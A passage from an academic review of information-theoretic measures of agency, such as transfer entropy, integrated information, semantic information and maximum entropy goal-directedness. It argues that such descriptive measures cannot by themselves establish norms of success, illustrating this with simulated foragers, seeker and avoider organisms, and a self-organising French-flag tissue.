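- which changes in its goal it can adapt to.

They also list other dimensions of agency, such as how many options a system has, how much its actions affect the world and how consistently it pursues a long-term goal. They do not combine these into a single number or calculate values for any system, so this is only a plan for a measure.

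The plan does handle the one-bit systems well. The reflex, the clock and the gate have fixed rules, and nothing they do affects the coin, so none of them would adapt if their actions began to have different effects. An ordinary thermostat wouldn't adapt either. In a better-insulated room its heater would run less, but it would still switch at the same temperatures.

However, whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on what the model includes. Over several years, its manufacturer might notice that houses have become better insulated and change the switching rule. In a model that includes the manufacturer and those years, the rule does adapt, and the adapting system is perhaps the company. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the variables in a model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass,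 although he could still walk around his garden.

### Where the agent ends and at what scale

An experimenter who intervenes on the environment must first decide where the system ends. If the system is only the reflex that copies a fair coin, its present state gives no information about its next state, and it receives 1 bit of transfer entropy from the coin. If the system also includes the device that tosses the coin, its present state gives 1 bit about its next state, and nothing outside influences it. Both descriptions are accurate, and no experiment on the reflex could show that either boundary is the right one.

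The choice of timescale causes a similar problem. If a researcher records the coin and the reflex only at every second step, the reflex will hold the result of a toss the researcher missed. The recorded toss then does not help predict the reflex's next recorded state, so transfer entropy is zero. Intervention fails as well, because setting the coin at a recorded step has no effect on the reflex two steps later, when the reflex has already copied a newer toss.

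Most research takes the boundary for granted, but some researchers have tried to calculate it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* looks for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. The measure compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if its parts were independent:

integration = log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / product of the probabilities of its parts ]

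A pattern's integration is the lowest value of this quantity across all ways of dividing the pattern, and the pattern counts as an entity if its integration is positive. For example, suppose two unconnected memory cells each start at 0 or 1 at random and never change. The pattern "the first cell is 0 now and 0 at the next step" has a probability of 1/2, while the probabilities of its two parts multiply to 1/4, so its integration is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit. The pattern "both cells are 0 now" has a probability of 1/4, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so its integration is zero and it is not an entity.

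These patterns extend through time as well as space. That matters when two gliders collide, because a method that examines each moment separately can't determine whether a glider that emerges is one of the original two. Extending patterns through time also allows an agent's boundary to change as it moves or grows, whereas the usual perception-action loop assigns the agent a fixed set of variables.

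The calculation is not feasible for large systems without substantial approximation. The thesis also acknowledges that many entities are not agents, such as a soap bubble, which counts as an entity because its parts make one another more probable. It defines action and perception for entities but leaves goals for later work. It reports that there is no accepted formal method for identifying entities in such systems.

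*A macro agent and its actions* uses integrated information to look for an agent's boundary and scale. Its simulated agent moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and is correct 97.7% of the time. At the finest scale, the agent consists of 72 simple switches. At a larger scale, groups of these switches form three hidden units and two motors, alongside two sensors. Each time step at this scale spans four of the smaller ones.

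The three hidden units contain 43 of the switches. In the state that the researchers analysed, Φ was 0.032 for these switches and 0.213 for the three units. The larger scale also explained the agent's actions better. To move left, one motor has to be on and the other off. At the level of the switches, each motor's state had its own cause, but the combination had a further cause only at the larger scale.

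This is only weak evidence that the calculation can discover the right scale, because the researchers had built the agent out of those groups. They also could not test every set of switches or every intermediate scale, and they acknowledge that some of these might have a higher Φ.

The calculated boundary is also odd in that it puts the sensors and motors in the environment, because their connections with the hidden units run in only one direction. This may be acceptable for a theory of consciousness, since people do not usually think their eyes are conscious. But someone who wants to know how an agent acts on the world will probably want to count its motors as part of the agent.

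### Whether agency is relative to a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the problem of boundaries. They argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of arbitrary commitments. They apply this to all four conditions they take from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.

The condition of individuality depends on the frame because nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables a causal model includes. Abel and colleagues adapt an argument by Kenton and colleagues that, in some cases, one choice of variables reveals an agent and another equally plausible choice does not. Interventions don't resolve this, because an intervention shows the effect of changing a variable but not which variables to include.

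The argument shows that the choice of boundary sometimes matters, but not quite that it is arbitrary. A cat may have several plausible boundaries, with or without its whiskers or gut bacteria, but a boundary around half the cat and half the sofa is implausible. Barandiaran and colleagues would explain this by the processes that keep the cat alive.

A measurement can also depend on a frame without being subjective. A train's speed, for example, depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Transfer entropy is likewise not subjective once researchers have agreed on a boundary, which partly answers Kagan and colleagues' objection to frame dependence. The analogy is limited because people who ask whether a thermostat is an agent usually want a single answer, while physicists don't need to decide which speed is the real one.

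A researcher who calculates the boundary must still choose a criterion first. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* uses one, and integrated information theory uses another. Abel and colleagues could reasonably count that choice as part of the frame.

In practice, it may be enough to repeat a comparison with several plausible boundaries around the agent. If a cat scores higher than a thermostat with all of them, the ranking does not depend on which one is chosen. A comparison is harder to interpret when the boundary changes from one measure to the next. In Albantakis's study, conditional autonomy covered the hidden and motor units, while Φ could cover only hidden units, so some of the disagreement between the measures may come from this difference in boundaries.

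## Whether a descriptive measure can become a normative account

If researchers agreed on where a cat ends and its surroundings begin, which of the cat's states to record and how to intervene on them, they could measure how much the surroundings affect what the cat does. They could not infer from that measurement whether the cat was hunting well, whether it ought to be hunting, or whether anyone should care what happens to it. People call all three questions normative, but an answer to one need not answer the others.

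### Three senses of "normative"

In theories of agency, a norm is usually a standard of success for the system itself. A bacterium succeeds by this standard when it reaches food and fails when it starves. The transfer entropy from nutrients to the bacterium's movement doesn't measure whether that movement brings it to food.

"Normative" can also describe principles about what an agent ought to choose. Many decision theorists say that people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values they place on its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Transfer entropy does not measure how well a choice meets this standard. Suppose three people read the same weather forecast every morning. One takes an umbrella only when the forecast is for rain, and another only when it is for sunshine. The transfer entropy from forecast to umbrella is the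 same for both. The third takes a light umbrella every day, whatever the forecast, so her transfer entropy is zero, but hers may well be the most sensible policy.

In a moral sense, normative questions concern standing and responsibility. A being has moral standing if others ought to take its interests into account, and it is responsible if it can deserve praise or blame. A patient under general anaesthetic hardly responds to her surroundings, so her transfer entropy is close to zero, but her moral standing is unchanged. A seismograph responds to every tremor but has no moral standing. Responsibility seems to require more than agency. A fox that kills hens is an agent by most accounts, but few people would blame it. Potter and Mitchell say that a system could meet all their criteria for agency, including the one about norms, and still lack free will, because free will also requires the capacity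 to reason about one's own reasons.

A burglar who escapes with the jewels has succeeded by his own standard, and may have chosen the best way to get them, but he has still done wrong. So even a measure of success by the system's own standard would not establish what the system ought to choose or how anyone ought to treat it.

### The relabelling argument

There is a simple argument that transfer entropy cannot be enough even to account for success. Food appears on the left or the right with equal probability, independently of everything that happened before. Two organisms can detect it, a seeker that always moves towards the food and an avoider that always moves away. Transfer entropy from the food's position to the organism's movement is one bit per trial for both, but only the seeker reaches the food.

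| Food | Seeker's movement | Avoider's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Right | Left |

Let F be the position of the food, M the organism's past movements and M′ its next movement. Then

T(F→M) = H(M′|M) − H(M′|M,F)

Past movements show where food was earlier but don't help predict where it is now, so the first term is 1 bit for both organisms. The food's position determines the next movement, so the second term is zero. Each organism therefore has a transfer entropy of 1 bit.

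The two scores have to be equal because the avoider's record is the seeker's record with the words "left" and "right" exchanged in the movement column. Entropy depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on their names, so exchanging the names changes only the order in which one adds up the terms. Conditional entropy behaves the same way, since a renamed past is as useful for prediction as the original. For any one-to-one renaming r of the system's states, past and future,

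T(E→r(S)) = T(E→S)

The seeker and the avoider have the same transfer entropy in the same situation, yet the seeker feeds every time and the avoider never feeds and so starves. Transfer entropy therefore does not determine success.

The argument also applies to mutual information, conditional autonomy and self-prediction, because they all depend only on probabilities. Intervention doesn't distinguish the two organisms either. If an experimenter places the food by tossing a coin, causal information flow is 1 bit for both. Combining several such measures into a profile doesn't help, because both organisms have the same profile.

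The information measures still come out equal for the seeker and the avoider if we also record whether each organism ate. The entry is always "yes" for the seeker and always "no" for the avoider, and a variable that never changes has zero entropy. Anyone who reads the record can see which organism is starving, but calculating the score removes this difference.

The argument is therefore consistent with success being an observable fact, since a biologist can see which organism eats. It concerns only measures that ignore the names of outcomes, so its conclusion is much weaker than the philosopher David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Some descriptive measures, such as correlation, don't ignore these names. If left is coded as −1 and right as +1, the correlation between the food's side and the direction of movement is +1 for the seeker and −1 for the avoider. But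 we can infer success from the sign only if we already know that food is good for the organism. If the food were replaced with poison, the correlations would be the same, but the avoider would be the successful one.

The argument also does not prove that transfer entropy has nothing to do with success. An organism that gets no information about the food will find it half the time. To do better, or worse, its movements have to depend on where the food is. With food equally likely on either side, the lowest possible error rate e is the one for which a coin with probability e of landing heads has an entropy of 1 − T bits. This gives the following limits:

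| Transfer entropy from food to movement (bits) | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 89% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Transfer entropy therefore limits how far the organism's success can depart from chance, but not in which direction.

Finally, equal scores might be the right result if the aim is to measure agency rather than success. People who make terrible choices are still making choices, so the avoider could be as much an agent as the seeker. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably disagree, because they require an agent's behaviour to serve a norm of its own. The relabelling argument can't settle this, because it assumes that starving is a failure for the organism, and nothing in the information measures supports that assumption.

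### Semantic information and staying alive

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert tried to include survival in the measure. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* defines semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. The paper contrasts this with syntactic information, which is any statistical dependence between the system and its environment, whether or not it affects the system's survival.

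Their calculation needs a viability function, which measures how well the system is maintaining its existence at a chosen later time. They use the negative of the entropy of the system's state at that time, because a bacterium whose state is highly uncertain is almost certainly dead. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium leave it alive, around one in 2 to the power of 46 million by one estimate.

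A system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. A mouse frozen solid, for example, has lower entropy than a living one. An alternative measure is the probability that the system is in one of the states in which it can maintain itself, but then someone has to specify those states.

The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and see what happens to viability:

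value of information = viability with the correlations intact − viability with them scrambled

Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If an experimenter moved the birds to random parts of the forest, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of them would starve within a year. The information in their memories therefore has high value.

Only some of a bird's information about the forest matters for its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert isolate that part by scrambling some of the information, treating certain states of the environment as if the bird could not tell them apart. They look for the scrambling that preserves the least information while leaving viability unchanged. The amount of information that remains is the amount of semantic information.

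In their example, food is in one of five places in a row and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places. Merging them leaves three possibilities, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of 1.37 bits. That is the semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. The value of the information is 22.1 bits, mainly because the model assigns a very high entropy to being dead.

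Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy when the system acquires its information over time instead of having it at the start. They scramble the system's response to its environment at every step, but leave the environment's response to the system unchanged. Complete scrambling reduces the transfer entropy from environment to system to zero. The "observed" semantic information is the smallest amount of transfer entropy that keeps viability at its original level. For example, if food is at A or B, an agent that looks before it moves always finds the food, but an agent whose observations are scrambled finds it only half the time.

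This deals with part of the relabelling argument. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that moves away from food. Its semantic information is again 1.37 bits, but the value of the information is −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer with less information. They interpret a negative value as a sign that information can mislead a system. The sign of the value distinguishes the agent that seeks food from the one that avoids it, which transfer entropy could not do.

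But the sign comes from the viability function. If one replaced viability with its negative, so that falling apart counted as success, the calculation would still work and the two agents would exchange signs. The amount of semantic information would stay the same, since it depends only on whether scrambling alters viability, not on the direction of the change. Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend their choice by arguing that viability applies to any physical system, that almost any other goal requires continued existence, and that viability might one day be derived from the dynamics of the system and its environment.

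Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, make the stronger claim that viability is endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself. They simulated a forager that moves at constant speed, burns energy and dies when it runs out. The forager turns towards food that it senses within a certain range. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

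The researchers added noise to the sensor, so that the forager's new direction could be off by any angle up to a limit. The transfer entropy from food to direction is log₂(1/η), where η is the limit as a fraction of 180 degrees. It is 1 bit for errors of up to 90 degrees either way and 3 bits for errors of up to 22.5 degrees. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Noise made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime up to a critical level, beyond which the lifetime fell sharply.

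This result is useful because it shows how much transfer entropy a forager needs and that any more would be wasted. A perfect sensor would have infinite transfer entropy in this model but hardly any advantage over a good one. The simulation also determines how long the forager lives, but Sowinski and colleagues supplied the standard that living longer is better by choosing lifetime as the measure of viability.

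A common objection to any standard based on persistence is that a durable rock also persists, usually for much longer than a bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer by scrambling the rocks too. If rocks were swapped between fields, about as many would crumble within a year as if they had been left in place, so the value of their information is very low. The value is similarly low for hurricanes over an hour, if they are moved to places with equally warm water and cool air. Potter and Mitchell's requirement that persistence be active also excludes rocks.

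The answer works for ordinary rocks, but under different starting conditions even salt crystals can have stored semantic information. Suppose half of the crystals are intact in dry caves and the other half have already dissolved in wet ground. Pairing crystals and places at random would put half of the intact crystals in wet ground, where they would dissolve, and the dissolved ones would not recover. The salt therefore has 1 bit of stored semantic information, with a positive value. The version based on transfer entropy avoids this result, because a crystal's present condition already determines its next one, so there is no transfer entropy to scramble. That seems a good reason to prefer it, particularly because Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information.

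Neither version answers the deeper part of the objection. Scrambling shows that the bird's survival depends on information and the rock's does not. It doesn't explain why survival should be a standard of success for the bird but not for the rock, which would score very well on it. The standard also gives odd results for some animals. A worker honeybee that detects a bear and stings it usually dies, so her information about the bear has a negative value and counts as misleading. If the system is the whole colony, the same information probably has a positive value. Someone therefore has to decide whose survival counts before the calculation can determine whether the bee made a mistake.

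### Goal-directedness relative to a chosen goal

A researcher could choose a goal for each system, rather than apply one standard to all of them, and measure how well that goal explains the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

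The researcher first chooses a utility function U, which gives a score to each outcome, and then works out what an agent pursuing U would do. Since agents can be more or less competent, there is a separate prediction for every average utility that an agent could achieve. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that average, so that it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. MEG takes the prediction that fits the system's actual behaviour best and compares it with random guessing:

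MEG = max average of [ log p(action | best-fitting pursuit of U) − log p(action | random choice) ]

If the system makes several decisions, the terms for all of them are added together.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time, when the cheese is placed at random on its left or right. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting prediction also gives an 80% probability of going towards the cheese, and MEG is 0.28 bits (0.19 nats, the unit the paper uses). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

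In this example, MEG equals the transfer entropy from cheese to movement, but the two can differ. If a mouse always goes left because its nest is there, the transfer entropy is zero, as it is for the person who always carries an umbrella, but the mouse's MEG is 1 bit if U rewards being on the left. A mouse that could not reach the cheese would have zero MEG for getting it, even if it always moved toward it. MEG can therefore detect steady pursuit of a goal, but only if the system can affect the outcome.

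The avoider, however, gets the same score as the seeker. MacDermott and colleagues point out in a footnote that a system can be just as goal-directed when it consistently achieves the worst outcome as when it achieves the best, since neither result is likely to be an accident. Their correction is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice would. The seeker then scores +1 bit for getting food and the avoider −1 bit. But the signs would be reversed if the researcher had chosen a utility function that rewarded keeping away from food, so the norm comes from outside the calculation, as it does with viability.

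MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to cases where the goal is unknown, such as a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences in an unidentified way. The researcher specifies a class of utility functions, and MEG uses the one that best predicts behaviour. This looks more like discovering a norm in the system. The original, unsigned measure doesn't show whether the avoider wants food or wants to keep away from it, because reversing a utility function doesn't change the score. With the correction, the best explanation is that the avoider wants to keep away from food and does so very effectively.

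On that reading, the avoider isn't failing when it starves. If one infers a system's goal from what it does most reliably, the system can make occasional mistakes, like the mouse that goes the wrong way 20% of the time, but it can hardly fail systematically. Yet the seeker and the avoider were supposed to illustrate systematic failure. A researcher could exclude the goal of avoiding food from the class of utility functions, perhaps because organisms need to eat, but this would introduce the norm through the choice of utility functions.

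Other measures of this kind require a similar choice. MacDermott and colleagues describe earlier work by Orseau and colleagues that assigns a starting probability to every possible utility function, then updates these probabilities on the system's behaviour to infer whether the system is an agent or "just a device". When several goals fit the behaviour equally well, the starting probabilities determine which is judged more likely. Research in this area continues, and Xu and Rivera published a related paper after MacDermott and colleagues' had been accepted.

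MEG models agents as pursuing expected utility. It uses this principle only to predict their behavior, though the principle sounds like advice. A smoker who goes out in the rain to buy cigarettes may score high on goal-directedness toward obtaining them, but it doesn't follow that he ought to buy them.

### Cells that build a flag

In the examples so far, someone had to supply the goal before the calculation could be used to judge success. A simulation of developing tissue shows what transfer entropy can contribute once the goal is supplied. In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) asked how cells that only keep themselves alive could come to build a large-scale pattern together. The pattern was the French flag, a standard problem in developmental biology in which a tissue has to organise itself into a blue, a white and a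 red stripe.

Each simulated cell could exchange molecules with its neighbours. The concentration of one kind of molecule set the cell's colour. Another kind, which the researchers called stress, had no direct effect on colour but could act as a signal. A small neural network, identical in every cell, controlled the exchange.

The researchers set the flag as the goal in two places. Evolution selected networks by the percentage of cells that had the right colour. During development, each cell received energy according to how closely its stripe matched the flag, and cells without energy died. After 250 generations, the tissues matched about 94% of the flag on average. When the researchers turned two columns of red cells white in one tissue, the tissue largely repaired the stripe within 10 steps.

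They then calculated transfer entropy in this tissue. Before step 60 of its development, transfer entropy from the red stripe to the white stripe peaked at about 250 bits. Soon afterwards, it was larger in the opposite direction, peaking at about 450 bits. These values are large because they add up the transfer entropies for all pairs of cells in the two stripes, which can count the same information many times. Pio-Lopez and colleagues suggest that the stripes took turns driving the process. Transfer entropy from a cell's stress to its neighbours' colours was also much higher than to its own colour, which suggests that stress worked mainly as a signal between cells.

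An intervention supported the importance of stress in this tissue. With stress held at zero, the tissue matched only 67% of the flag on average, and the cells of the red stripe died. But only this one of the ten successful tissues depended on stress to survive, and three did better without it. High transfer entropy from a signal in one tissue is therefore weak evidence that tissues in general need that signal.

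None of these values depends on the flag being the goal. Suppose that, after recording a run in which the tissue matched 95% of the flag, the researchers decided the red and blue stripes should have been swapped. Every transfer entropy value would stay the same, but the tissue would now match little more than a third of the pattern. In another experiment, the researchers did change the target at step 60, while the tissues were still developing, and the ten tissues went on to match 74% of the new pattern on average.

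Transfer entropy at a single step can be negative even when a cell is changing to exactly the colour that the flag requires. The measure compares how probable the actual event was with and without the source. If a forecast gave the cell's next colour a probability of 1/4 using a neighbour's stress and 1/2 without it, the value is log₂(1/2), or −1 bit. Pio-Lopez and colleagues describe such information as misleading, which it is for an observer trying to predict the cell.

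If the flag had become the tissue's own norm, this was because the programmers wrote a rule linking it to energy, so that cells that failed to build it died. This would fit the idea that self-maintenance gives rise to norms, and the simulation may be a good model of how the needs of single cells could extend to a whole body. But nobody needs transfer entropy to find the programmers' rule, and transfer entropy would not reveal it to someone who didn't know it.

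Albantakis made a similar point about the simulated organisms in *A Tale of Two Animats*, which had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Of 50 populations, 13 evolved to do so perfectly. Saying that they try to catch small blocks describes their behaviour perfectly, but she had imposed this goal on them. Any correlation between their internal states and the blocks was meaningful to her as the investigator, but this did not show that it was meaningful to the organisms. She proposed looking for goals in the causes and effects within an integrated system, though she left open what kind of structure a goal would require.

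Her proposal runs into a version of the relabelling argument. Suppose we swapped the connections to the organism's left and right motors. The motors lie outside the integrated part of its network, so for any given state of that part, its integrated information and its internal causes and effects would not change. But the organism would move left where it used to move right, and would presumably fail at the task.

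### The reply that the measures were never meant to be normative

Supporters of information measures can reply that these criticisms fault the measures for failing to do something they weren't designed to do. Schreiber designed transfer entropy to detect which of two systems influences the other. Nobody faults a thermometer for not showing which temperature is healthy; doctors combine its reading with what they know about fever. Similarly, Sowinski and colleagues combined transfer entropy with lifetime and found how good a forager's sensor needs to be, and Pio-Lopez and colleagues used transfer entropy to trace signals in a tissue whose goal they already knew.

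This reply seems right for most uses of the measures. Supplying a norm openly is also better than hiding one, because other researchers can then replace it and see what changes. They could recalculate the value of a bee's information for the colony's survival, or a mouse's goal-directedness towards its nest instead of the cheese.

The reply is weaker when a researcher presents the score as a degree of agency. If agency includes acting for the system's own goals, as many definitions say, a score that doesn't take those goals into account measures at most part of agency. A researcher can avoid this problem by calling the quantity autonomy or influence, as Bertschinger and colleagues did, or by defining agency without norms and defending that definition.

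A descriptive measure fails altogether as a normative account when someone treats a higher score as an improvement. Noisier movements might well raise a child's autonomy as Bermperidis and colleagues define it, but to judge whether the child would be better off, one would have to know what the child was trying to do.
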